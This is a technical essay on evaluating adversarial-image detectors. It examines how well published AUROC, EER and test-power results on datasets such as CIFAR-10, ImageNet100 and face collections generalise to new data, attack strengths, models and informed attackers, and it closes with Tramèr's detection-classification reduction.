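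ACER is a fair forecast of a detector's error on new attacks only if researchers choose the threshold before seeing the test attacks. In the held-out-methods test on UniAttackData+, the ACER of each of four detectors equals its EER to two decimal places. A threshold chosen in advance would rarely make the two types of error so nearly equal. The most likely explanation is that researchers chose the thresholds using the test results, which someone facing a new attack could not do.

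#### Error rates for the face attacks

Wang and colleagues give no error rates for their face tests, but a reader can estimate them from AUROC. If natural and adversarial scores follow bell curves of equal width, then:

EER = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula works fairly well for HiPTune on UniAttackData+. It predicts an EER of 7.6% on known methods and 15.4% on held-out methods, and Liu and colleagues measured 7.6% and 14.7%. It is less accurate for held-out types, where it predicts 29.6% and they measured 26.0%.

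For Perturbation Forgery, the formula gives an EER of about 5% on TIP-IM, 8% on Adv-Makeup and 16% on AMT-GAN. At 16%, the detector would reject 160 of every 1,000 genuine customers and accept 160 of every 1,000 AMT-GAN images. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. These are rough estimates, and the detector's real error rates could be considerably lower, as they were on CIFAR-10.

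### Adversarial faces made with diffusion models

Researchers also use diffusion models to make adversarial faces. One such attack, Adv-Diffusion, redraws parts of the face. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) says its images are higher quality than those from earlier methods but transfer poorly between recognisers. *DiffAttack* (2026) presents a newer method, unrelated to the Diff-Attack in the ImageNet tests, and reports better transfer than noise-based and make-up attacks and more consistent facial structure than Adv-Diffusion. These comparisons measure how well the images mislead recognisers and how natural they look, but neither determines how easily a detector would find them.

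No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a single-image detector's AUROC on adversarial faces. The closest work on detection is *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* by Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin (2026), who make a patch of FGSM noise, smooth it with a diffusion model and place it on a face. To detect the patch, they compute short codes called perceptual hashes for the altered picture and its clean original, then count the differences. More than five differences in any of four hashes triggers an alarm, and several other comparisons with the original can also trigger one.

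This method can help an investigator who has the original photograph, but a bank that receives a new selfie has no original to compare it with. The customer's stored photograph would not work as a substitute, because any two photographs of the same person differ in lighting, pose and background.

Two tests on diffusion-made deepfakes offer only indirect evidence, because their generators create or edit faces but are not designed to mislead a particular recogniser. *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025) trains a detector on an early face-swapping method and tests it on pictures from 13 newer diffusion models. It reports that most existing models of this kind overfit to the training fakes, while its own generalises much better. HiPTune's AUROC was only 0.776 in the hardest UniAttackData+ test, where about three quarters of the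 fake videos come from diffusion-based generators.

Deepfake detectors might still catch some adversarial faces by recognising traces left by the diffusion model. *StyleAT* (2026) warns that these detectors often generalise poorly to unseen generators and that white-box attackers can evade them. It also notes that detecting an edit does not show whose face is in the picture.

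## Does a score carry over to other datasets, attack strengths and target models?

A high AUROC on unseen attacks carries over to only some new conditions. Perturbation Forgery kept its AUROC when the attacked classifier changed and lost about 0.04 when the attack was half as strong. But when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on ImageNet100, it scored about 0.4, which is worse than chance. Some other detectors rely on the activations of one classifier, so they may not work as well with another. A threshold set on one dataset can also cause many more false alarms on another.

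### New datasets

Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Perturbation Forgery and tested them all on ImageNet100. They trained the first on CIFAR-10 images only and the second on images from both datasets. They trained the third on ImageNet100 images only, but took the statistics for its artificial noise from CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC for six of the nine attacks.

| Attack | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on both | Trained on ImageNet100 with CIFAR-10 noise |
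|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.418 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| PGD | 0.415 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| DIM | 0.428 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| MIM | 0.398 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| NIM | 0.409 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| AutoAttack | 0.426 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The first version ranked slightly more than half of the pairs of clean and adversarial images backwards. The cause is probably something about the images, because all nine scores lie within 0.03 of each other. Unfamiliar attacks were not the reason, since the first version did no better on RFGSM (0.416), a close variant of FGSM.

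Resolution is one likely cause. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, and the program enlarges them to 256, so each original pixel spreads over 8 by 8 pixels. ImageNet100 pictures grow only from 224 to 256. An enlarged CIFAR-10 picture has almost no fine detail, and any noise added at the original size becomes smooth blobs. A detector trained on such pictures may rely on blobs that attacks on ImageNet100 do not produce. It may also misclassify the fine detail of a sharp photograph as noise.

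SPAD has a similar weakness. Wang, Xian and colleagues report that a version trained on LFW failed to detect adversarial faces from CelebA-HQ, but they give no figures. They suspect CelebA-HQ is harder because of its high resolution and varied backgrounds. The training pictures were probably blurrier than the test pictures here too. LFW photographs are only 250 pixels wide, so a face cropped from one must be enlarged to reach 256 pixels, while CelebA-HQ pictures are shrunk from 1,024. The GAN used to sharpen CelebA-HQ may have added to the difference.

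Neither paper tests these explanations. Researchers could shrink ImageNet100 photographs to 32 pixels, attack them at that size and enlarge them the same way as the CIFAR-10 pictures. If the CIFAR-10 detector worked on these images, resolution would be the main problem. If it still failed, the content of the pictures or some other processing step would be more likely to be the cause.

The SPAD paper also calls its method "domain-agnostic" because it works on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as well as faces. The term describes the training procedure, which researchers can repeat on each dataset, rather than an already trained detector.

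#### Why joint training is only a partial answer

Training on both datasets restored an AUROC of at least 0.99 on every attack, but the training data then included natural images from ImageNet100, the test dataset. The result shows that one network can handle two datasets it has seen, but not how it would do on a third. A better test would leave one dataset out of training, for example by training on CIFAR-10 and the face collections and testing on ImageNet100. Wang and colleagues report no such test.

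The third version's scores differ from those of the ordinary ImageNet100 detector by at most 0.0032, about as much as retraining with a new random seed can change them. The noise statistics can therefore come from another dataset, at least between these two, while the natural images apparently need to resemble those the detector will be used on. A bank with many customer photographs could retrain on them, but a website that accepts uploads from any camera or editing program would find it harder to collect a representative set.

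### Weaker and stronger attacks

Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the FGSM noise used in training and the strength of the PGD attack used in testing. These are the AUROC scores on ImageNet100:

| Budget in training | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 6/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.9911 | 0.9914 | 0.9920 | 0.9964 |
| 4/255 | 0.9513 | 0.9912 | 0.9957 | 0.9994 |
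| 2/255 and 4/255 | 0.9910 | 0.9907 | 0.9968 | 0.9994 |

The standard detector, trained at 4/255, ranks 4.9% of pairs wrongly when the attack uses 2/255, while a detector trained at 2/255 ranks only 0.9% wrongly. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the first detector catches about 51% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate and the second about 85%. CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.9554 and 0.9920.

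Weaker attacks leave less evidence. In the earlier example, random changes of 4 steps added 16 to a natural variance of 64. Halving the budget to 2 steps would cut the added variance to a quarter, or 4, while natural photographs would still differ just as much in graininess.

Attacks at 2/255 still leave detectable evidence, since the detector trained at that level found it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the standard detector missed it because the weak noise was too far from its training noise. Distance alone can't explain this, because 8/255 is further from the training level of 4/255 than 2/255 is, yet the detector scored 0.9994 on attacks at 8/255. The direction of the difference probably matters more. A weaker attack falls between the training noise and natural images, where the detector has not learned to give high scores.

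Training at both strengths avoids most of the trade-off, but the defender has to guess the range in advance. The published tests go no lower than 2/255, and an attacker has a reason to use the smallest change that works. On CIFAR-10, some of Metzen and colleagues' attacks succeeded with changes of at most 1/255. Very weak attacks matter less for a model such as ArcFace, because most gradient-based attacks at 5/255 failed to mislead it.

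#### The same problem at a fixed threshold

The drop can be much steeper when a detector has to make yes-or-no decisions. Wang, Xian and colleagues trained simple detectors on FGSM faces at one attack strength and tested them at others. The detector trained at 5/255 caught 99.7% of faces at 5/255, 54.3% at 3/255, 9.2% at 2/255 and 1.4% at 1/255.

Training on weaker attacks helped, but only down to a certain strength. The detector trained at 3/255 caught 86.8% of attacks at 2/255. The one trained at 2/255 caught 99.9% at 10/255 but none at 2/255. The researchers say training can fail when the noise is too small. Perturbation Forgery did not have this problem at 2/255, perhaps because its noise varies more.

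Testing at only one strength can also hide differences between attacks. The detector in *USAD* judges 50 images at a time, and its "test power" is the share of attacked batches that it flags. For five attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, its power ranged from 0.966 to 1.000 at a strength of 4/255. At 1/255, it ranged from 0.135 for FGSM to 0.748 for AutoAttack.

### New target models

For the cross-model test, Wang and colleagues took FGSM noise from attacks on WideResNet-28 and tested the detector on CIFAR-10 images made to mislead ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. AUROC was between 0.9928 and 0.9990 on all nine attacks. No score was more than 0.0019 below the WideResNet-28 result, a difference within the usual variation from retraining.

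This is good evidence that the detector does not depend closely on the attacked classifier. The detector never uses the classifier's activations, so it only needs the noise to look similar. However, all three classifiers are closely related residual networks, and the test does not include a vision transformer. The test also covers only gradient-based attacks, so it does not show whether scores on diffusion-based attacks would carry over. Those scores may depend on traces of a particular diffusion model.

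#### Detectors that judge a batch

The *USAD* study includes a transformer among its target models and compares its detector with an earlier one, SAMMD. Both detectors use a classifier's activations to compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of natural images.

To set a threshold, the program mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times and measures the difference each time. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than about 95% of the random ones, so it flags about 5% of natural batches. SAMMD measures whether the average activations differ, using the same kind of distance as EPS-AD. USAD instead combines how widely the activations spread with how they vary when the program adds random noise to each image 200 times.

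In the test of new target models, both detectors used the activations of a ResNet-18, while the attacks targeted four different networks. The table shows SAMMD's test power on CIFAR-10 at an attack strength of 4/255, with 50 adversarial images per batch.

| Attacked network | AutoAttack | BIM | C&W | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.995 | 0.689 | 0.434 | 0.610 | 0.562 |
| WideResNet-28 | 0.387 | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.769 | 0.319 |
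| WideResNet-70 | 0.398 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.792 | 0.199 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.279 | 0.600 | 0.403 |

On AutoAttack, SAMMD's power fell from 0.995 to below 0.4 when the images were made against any of the three other networks instead of ResNet-18. Those images may disturb ResNet-18's activations less, or in a different way. FGSM was an exception, as power was higher for both WideResNets than for ResNet-18. FGSM takes a single step, which may fit the noise less closely to the attacked network and so make it affect other networks more.

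Some of the smaller differences are uncertain. For PGD on ResNet-18, the same paper reports a power for SAMMD of 0.562 here and 0.832 elsewhere, under what appear to be the same conditions. The drop on AutoAttack is too large for a discrepancy of this size to explain.

USAD had a power of 1.000 in every case where it used activations from a network other than the one attacked. For BIM images made against WideResNet-28, its power was 1.000 with ResNet-18's activations but 0.860 with WideResNet-28's own. Which network supplies the activations can therefore matter more than whether it is the one attacked.

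#### Test power is not AUROC

A batch detector can combine weak evidence from many images, so its power cannot be compared with an AUROC for single images. Suppose a detector has bell-shaped scores and an AUROC of 0.60 on single images. The mean scores for natural and adversarial images are 0.36 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of 50 independent images makes this gap √50 times as large relative to the spread, or about 2.5 standard deviations. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector would flag about 81% of batches in which every image is adversarial.

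Under the same assumptions, a power of 0.995 corresponds to a single-image AUROC of about 0.66, and a power of 0.387 to about 0.55. These figures illustrate how a modest change in the evidence from each image can produce a large change in power. They are not estimates of SAMMD's performance on single images, because SAMMD does not simply average scores. The two measures also have different baselines: guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but a power of 0.05.

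Power also depends on the size of the batch and the share of its images that are adversarial. In a test with PGD at 8/255, USAD's power was 0.650 when 10% of a 50-image batch was adversarial, and 0.961 when 10% of a 1,000-image batch was. When only 1% of the 1,000 images were adversarial, its power was 0.067, hardly more than its false alarm rate.

#### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that relies on a classifier's activations may stop working when a company upgrades the classifier. *GraphRectify* is meant to make part of the detector reusable. The detector converts activations from four layers into lists of 128 numbers, and a small network analyzes how the lists relate. After an upgrade, GraphRectify keeps this network fixed and trains new layers to translate the new classifier's activations. It also adds small corrections based on how the old classifier responds to the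 same image.

The table compares this approach with reusing the old detector directly and with training a new one. The AUROC scores are averages over three datasets (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN, which contains street numbers) and over different amounts of training data.

| Change of classifier | Direct reuse | New detector | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
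| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |

Direct reuse clearly fails, but the very low scores exaggerate the mismatch between classifiers. The attacks in this test also tried to lower the detector's score, so even a detector with no useful information could have an AUROC below 0.5. Direct reuse on MobileNetV2 also relied on random translation layers because the layer sizes differ, so its AUROC of 0.141 is weak evidence of how much of the old detector's training carried over.

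GraphRectify has a modest advantage over a new detector, and only with enough training data. With 1% of the data (420 images for CIFAR-10), the new detector averaged 0.789 and GraphRectify 0.764, but GraphRectify led from 5% upwards. It also requires running the old classifier alongside the new one, and its training needs attack images made against the new classifier. An image-only detector such as Perturbation Forgery may avoid this work, if its cross-model results hold for other kinds of network.

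### What happens to a fixed threshold?

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests new datasets and new attacks with a threshold set only on natural images. Its detector, SAEgis, protects a model that describes pictures in words. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that represents the model's activations using a few features from a large set, here 64 out of 32,768. The researchers used 800 natural and 100 adversarial images to find the 256 features that respond most to attacks. For a new image x, the detector counts how many of these are active, averaged over the set T of image patches:

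N(x) = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σᵢ 1[aᵢₜ(x) > 0]

Here aᵢₜ is the activation of feature i at patch t. The strongest version averages this count over three layers of the model. Its threshold is the level that only 2 of 100 other natural images exceed.

The paper reports precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the same as TPR). Each test used 100 natural and 100 adversarial images, so we can calculate the exact number of false alarms from these figures. Each cell in the table gives the number of attacks caught, then the number of false alarms. NIPS17 and LLaVA contain everyday pictures, and Medical contains medical images.

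| Calibrated on | Tested on | SSA-CWA | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | NIPS17 | 100, 0 | 100, 1 | 100, 1 |
| LLaVA | LLaVA | 100, 2 | 99, 2 | 99, 2 |
| Medical | Medical | 92, 2 | 91, 5 | 92, 5 |
| NIPS17 | Medical | 93, 1 | 90, 1 | 92, 1 |
| LLaVA | Medical | 97, 13 | 91, 3 | 93, 2 |
| Medical | NIPS17 | 100, 3 | 100, 19 | 100, 22 |
| Medical | LLaVA | 100, 2 | 99, 10 | 99, 16 |

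On a familiar dataset, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of natural images on average, which was its target. On a new dataset, it flagged about 8% on average and 22% in the worst case. The worst case was measured on only 100 natural images, so it is consistent with a true rate between about 15% and 31%, still far above the target. The paper's summary measure, F1, fell only from 97.3% to 94.4%, which makes the change look small.

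SAEgis still did much better on new datasets than a simpler detector that compares an image's activations with the averages for natural and adversarial images. The three-layer version of the simpler detector had a slightly higher average F1 than SAEgis on familiar datasets, at 98.0%, but fell to 82.2% on new ones. A test on familiar datasets alone would therefore have ranked it above SAEgis, even though it does worse on new data.

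The effect of changing the attack depended on which layers the detector used. The researchers chose features using SSA-CWA and tested the detector on M-Attack and FOA-Attack. With three layers, it still caught between 90% and 99% of attacked images. With only the layer that passes image information to the language model, it caught between 28% and 58%. However, the researchers picked the layers partly by their results on FOA-Attack with medical images, which is also one of the reported tests. M-Attack and FOA-Attack are also similar, and activate nearly the same features in the first layer.

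The paper describes three ways the fixed threshold failed. Natural images from a new dataset sometimes activated more of the selected features, which caused false alarms. In another case, the counts shifted downwards and the detector missed attacks. In the third, a new attack produced counts that overlapped with those of natural images. Only the third problem necessarily lowers AUROC, because the first two can leave the ranking unchanged.

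Resetting the threshold can fix such a shift when natural and adversarial scores remain well separated. *USAD* tested its two measurements separately on CIFAR-10.1, a newer image set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of natural batches instead of the target 5%. With new thresholds that flagged only 1% of those batches, both still caught more than 99.5% of the PGD batches at 4/255. A new threshold would not help the version of Perturbation Forgery trained on CIFAR-10 when it is applied to ImageNet100, because it ranks natural and adversarial images from that dataset in nearly random order.

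## What can a fixed list of attacks not show?

A fixed list of attacks can show that a detector detects those attacks well on average, but not that it would detect every attack. Perturbation Forgery's average AUROC on five CIFAR-10 attacks falls from 0.997 to 0.909 when the attacker knows the detector, and a better attack might lower it further. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt claims that a detector catches every attack. A detector that did so within a set limit on pixel changes could be turned into a classifier far more robust than researchers know how to build.

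Fixed lists are still an easy way to compare detectors and find weaknesses, and they are most relevant when attackers use the same public tools as the testers.

### Average and worst-case claims

A published AUROC covers only the images that one attack produces. The claim that a detector is robust within a budget is much stronger, because it covers every image an attacker could make. To express it as an AUROC, we replace each attacked image with the lowest-scoring image x̂ that lies within ε of the natural image x and misleads the target model:

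AUROC(worst) = P( min s(x̂) > s(x′) )

Here s is the detector's score and x′ is another random natural image. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 picture can take nine values, unless it is close to 0 or 255. The number of images the minimum covers is therefore more than 143,000 digits long. The ImageNet100 suite of Wang and colleagues tests at most 13 of these images for each photograph.

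The worst-case score of Granese and colleagues lies between these two measures. It takes the minimum over a list of attacks, and the attackers do not know the detector. Granese and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave attackers who know the detector to future work.

Wang and colleagues say their detector can detect "any unseen" gradient-based, generative or physical attack, but the average scores they report do not support such a broad claim.

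### A detector that passes every listed attack

A detector can do well on every attack in a list and fail on one outside it. Suppose a detector responds only to fine noise that varies from pixel to pixel, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width. Attacks A to D leave such noise. Attack E, which is not on the list, changes colours smoothly over larger areas and slightly reduces the fine noise.

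| Attack | On the list? | Mean score relative to natural images, in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | +3.3 | 0.99 |
| B | yes | +3.4 | 0.99 |
| C | yes | +3.3 | 0.99 |
| D | yes | +3.5 | 0.99 |
| E | no | −0.5 | 0.36 |

Someone can use attack E without knowing anything about the detector. Adding more attacks like A to D would not reveal the problem. Even if the testers included attack E with 19 attacks like A to D, the average AUROC would still be about 0.96.

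EPS-AD scored an AUROC above 0.99 on all eight gradient-based attacks in the main ImageNet100 comparison but only 0.15 on Diff-PGD. If the list had included only gradient-based attacks, EPS-AD would have looked like the best detector available.

### How much does each extra attack add?

Suppose that a share q of all attack methods would defeat a detector, and that a tester picks n methods at random. The chance that the list includes none of the methods that would defeat it is:

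(1 − q)ⁿ

If about 15% of attack methods defeated the detector, an ideal random sample of 19 attacks would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. So even detecting all 19 could not rule out that this many methods defeat it.

The 19 attacks in Wang and colleagues' suite are not independent, so they provide weaker evidence than 19 independent attacks would. If all attacks of the same type gave the same result, the suite would amount to about four samples, one each for gradient-based, GAN-based, diffusion-based and physical attacks. Four samples would have a 5% chance of missing every successful method even if q, the share of methods that succeed, were 53%. Attackers also have a reason to look for methods that work, so a random sample may understate the risk.

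The gradient-based attacks are especially similar. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues built six versions of Perturbation Forgery, each taking its starting noise from a different attack (FGSM, BIM, PGD, DIM, MIM or NIM). They tested each version on the other five attacks. The lowest of the 30 scores was 0.9935, so starting noise from any one of these attacks was enough to detect the others almost perfectly. High scores on BIM, PGD and MIM are therefore closer to one successful test than to three.

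The published figures for this experiment probably contain a small copying error. The five scores for the version that starts from FGSM match, to four decimal places, the scores listed for SPAD elsewhere in the same supplement. They differ from the scores listed there for Perturbation Forgery by at most 0.0027, which is too little to affect the conclusion.

Attacks with the same name can also differ more than these six do. Granese and colleagues showed this in an artificial example with 600 points from two overlapping groups and a very small classifier. One version of PGD pushed points into the wrong group's region, and the other pushed them to where the classifier was most uncertain. A detector trained on the first version was 71% accurate on it and 62% accurate on the second. A detector trained on the second version was 87% accurate on it and 63% accurate on the first. A list that included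 only the name "PGD" would not show which version the testers had used.

### Tuning a detector to a public list

Researchers who know which attacks a detector will be tested on can adjust it until it does well on those attacks, even without training it on any images from them.

Wang and colleagues say the main limitation of their method was finding good settings for its artificial noise, which required repeated experiments. They began with small random changes to the noise distribution and increased them until the results seemed close to the best possible. They also show that two thresholds in the mask, one for edges and one for areas important to the classifier, strongly affect detection of M3D and Diff-PGD. Both attacks are in the test suite, and the paper mentions no separate attacks for choosing the settings. If Wang and colleagues chose these thresholds using the test results, M3D and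 Diff-PGD were not fully unseen.

Performance reportedly stays consistent even when the noise distribution settings are not ideal. But that does not help with the mask thresholds, which matter most for the attacks that are hardest to detect.

Choosing the best of many versions raises the reported score even if none is better than the others. Suppose a team tries 20 settings that all have a true AUROC of 0.92, and measures each on 1,000 natural and 1,000 adversarial images. The standard error is 0.0064, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.932 on average. That gain of 0.012 is larger than Perturbation Forgery's 0.008 lead over DIRE on Diff-PGD. The gain would be smaller if the team used the same images for every setting, because the errors would be correlated.

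A public list can also shape a detector's whole design. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* combines four detectors, each trained on one of the four attack objectives in Granese and colleagues' suite, and tests the combination on that same suite. Covering several objectives is a sensible response to a known weakness, but a good result on the suite would not show how well the combination handles a fifth objective.

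Researchers can limit this problem by choosing all settings on one group of attacks and keeping another group for a single final test. The second group needs to include types of attack that the first does not, since holding out PGD after tuning on BIM would make little difference.

### What does "adaptive" mean?

An adaptive attack is usually designed against a particular defence. Wang and colleagues call AutoAttack, BPDA+EOT and Minimum-Margin adaptive, and say such attacks exploit the weak points of each defence. But the attackers in their main ImageNet100 test did not know the detector, so they could not have adapted any of the three attacks to Perturbation Forgery.

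The label describes what these attacks can do in other settings. AutoAttack includes methods that adjust their step size as they attack a classifier. The undefended ResNet-50 in this test does not block or randomise gradients, so BPDA+EOT probably had no such defence to bypass.

The "adaptive" attacks also appear to have been no harder to detect than the ordinary gradient-based ones. Perturbation Forgery's average AUROC was 0.9937 on these three attacks and 0.9910 on the five ordinary ones. SPAD and EPS-AD also scored slightly higher on the "adaptive" attacks.

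In other papers, an "adaptive" attacker knows the detector, so Perturbation Forgery's 0.994 on AutoAttack and a score near 0.8 from one of those papers come from very different tests.

### The white-box test of Perturbation Forgery

Wang and colleagues ran a separate test in which the attacker knew both the classifier and the detector. It used only CIFAR-10 and five gradient-based attacks, at the usual budget of 4/255. The table compares the AUROC scores from this test with those from the ordinary one.

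| Attack | Attacker does not know the detector | Attacker knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.9965 | 0.9180 |
| PGD | 0.9965 | 0.9168 |
| DIM | 0.9947 | 0.9062 |
| MIM | 0.9980 | 0.9031 |
| AutoAttack | 0.9988 | 0.9019 |
| Average | 0.9969 | 0.9092 |

The detector ranks 0.3% of pairs wrongly in the first column and 9.1% in the second, about 30 times as many. AutoAttack was the easiest attack to detect when the attacker did not know the detector and the hardest when the attacker did. The gaps between attacks are small, but these results give no reason to think that scores from the ordinary test predict which attack will be hardest to detect in a white-box test.

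An average AUROC of 0.9092 is still far above chance, so the detector kept much of its ability to rank attacked images above clean ones. Its usefulness at a strict threshold is less clear. Under the bell-curve assumption, this AUROC corresponds to catching about 33% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 98% in the ordinary test. The true rate may be higher than 33%, because the same assumption gave too low an estimate for this detector before.

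The test cannot establish robustness to white-box attacks, although Wang and colleagues say the result demonstrates it and suggest that their "open covering" may explain it. A white-box attack is a search for images that mislead the classifier and escape the detector. If a search finds few such images, they may be rare, or the search may have been poor. A better search can only lower the detector's worst-case score, so the published figures give an upper limit on its worst-case performance but no lower limit.

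Wang and colleagues used only one setting for the balance between the attacker's two goals. In the experiments of Metzen and colleagues, the detector either worked or was close to guessing, depending on that balance. Wang and colleagues also do not report how many of the white-box images misled the classifier. If many did not, the test included images that a defender could safely miss.

The test does not cover attackers who know the detector and use a generator network or a diffusion model. It also does not cover ImageNet100 or faces.

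### Two 2026 tests with informed attackers

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their response-profile detector, which compares an image with general text prompts, against attackers who knew the detector. The table compares the AUROC scores from this test with those from their ordinary test, in which the detector had trained on the same attack.

| Dataset | Attack | Attacker does not know the detector | Attacker knows the detector |
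|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 0.996 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flow | 0.999 | 0.769 |
| STL-10 | PGD | 0.980 | 0.860 |
| STL-10 | C&W | 0.982 | 0.814 |
| STL-10 | Flow | 0.995 | 0.841 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack that was easiest to detect in the ordinary test was again the hardest when the attacker knew the detector. The two tests used different set-ups, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole drop. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not report how often the informed attacks succeeded. They do show that their detector beat four simpler ones, which scored between 0.617 and 0.784 under the same procedure.

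The same researchers designed another detector specifically for informed attackers in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). It adds a second network, called a verifier, that measures its agreement with the classifier's prediction. The verifier is trained on attacks that take it into account, using "signatures", or patterns of activations typical of each class.

This test is more informative because it includes only attacks that misled the classifier and reports detection rates as well as AUROC. Each cell below gives AUROC, then the share of attacks caught at a threshold meant to flag 5% of natural images. The first three attacks change each pixel by at most 8/255, and the last limits the overall size of the change.

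| Dataset | PGD | APGD | Based on AutoAttack | C&W (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791, 39% | 0.791, 39% | 0.792, 39% | 0.645, 3% |
| SVHN | 0.808, 42% | 0.807, 42% | 0.812, 43% | 0.715, 2% |
| STL-10 | 0.799, 47% | 0.799, 47% | 0.799, 47% | 0.879, 62% |

The first three columns are nearly identical, although the verifier had trained on PGD and not on the other two attacks. The fourth column shows that doing well on those two unseen attacks revealed little about how the verifier would handle a different kind of change. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it caught fewer C&W images than a detector that flagged 5% of all images at random. Its AUROC on SVHN was still 0.715, and a reader who saw only that number would think the detector was much more useful.

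Even so, the verifier did much better than four simpler detectors against informed PGD attackers. The simpler detectors had AUROC scores from 0.006 to 0.370 and missed at least 96% of the attacks. Most of the difference comes from training against informed attackers. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, removing this training lowered the verifier's AUROC from 0.817 to 0.010. The signatures helped the verifier label natural images but slightly reduced its ability to detect attacks.

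Perturbation Forgery's white-box average of 0.909 is higher than any of the verifier's scores on CIFAR-10, but this does not show that it is more robust, because a high AUROC can result from a weak attack as well as a strong detector. The verifier faced attacks with twice the pixel budget, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far confirmed that those attacks succeeded.

Many earlier detectors failed when researchers retested them against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. Readers can use Tramèr's result to identify suspicious claims without waiting for such a test.

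### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr proved that detection and classification are nearly equivalent tasks against worst-case attacks if computing time does not matter, even though detection seems easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

In this proof, a "detector" is a whole system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a natural image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

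- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x.

The theorem shows that such a system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. If the original system fails on a share β of natural images, the new classifier fails on at most that share.

#### Building the classifier

Given an image x̂, which someone may have altered, the new classifier works as follows:

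1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image.
3. If it finds none, it guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. There are three possibilities.

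**The detector accepts x̂.** Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector's label must be correct.

**The detector rejects x̂, and the search finds an accepted image x′.** The distance from x to x̂ is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from x̂ to x′. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The image x′ is therefore also within ε of x, so its label must be correct.

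If the detector rejects x̂, the search must find something, because the natural image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.

The classifier is therefore correct on x̂ whenever the detector is robust on x. For example, a detector that is robust at 4/255 would give a classifier that is robust at 2/255. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

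The search in the second step makes the classifier impractical, because even at 2/255 there are far too many images to check. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. It therefore also rejects natural images on which the classifier is not robust.

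#### Checking published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to examine 14 published detectors. For each one, he estimated the robust accuracy that its results would imply if they held against every attack:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − FPR − FNR − R

FNR is the share of attacks the detector misses, and R is the classifier's error rate on natural images. He then compared this with the accuracy of the best available robust classifier at half the distance.

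For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was more accurate than the best real one, often by a large margin. The exceptions were 2019 detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. The table shows both, plus three detectors from earlier sections and a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best robust classifier at ε/2 |
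|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (ℓ2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| KD-BU | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (ℓ2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (ℓ2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Feature Squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (ℓ2) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 30% | 55% |

Another of the 14 reported good results on MNIST with a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. With such a budget, an attacker could often replace one digit with an image of another, which no detector could recognise as altered. The attack in that test must therefore have been far from the strongest possible.

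An implausible result could mean that the detector's designers had unknowingly made a major advance in robust classification. Tramèr considers it more likely that the detectors would fail against stronger attacks. Most of the papers presented results on a fixed set of attacks as evidence about all attacks.

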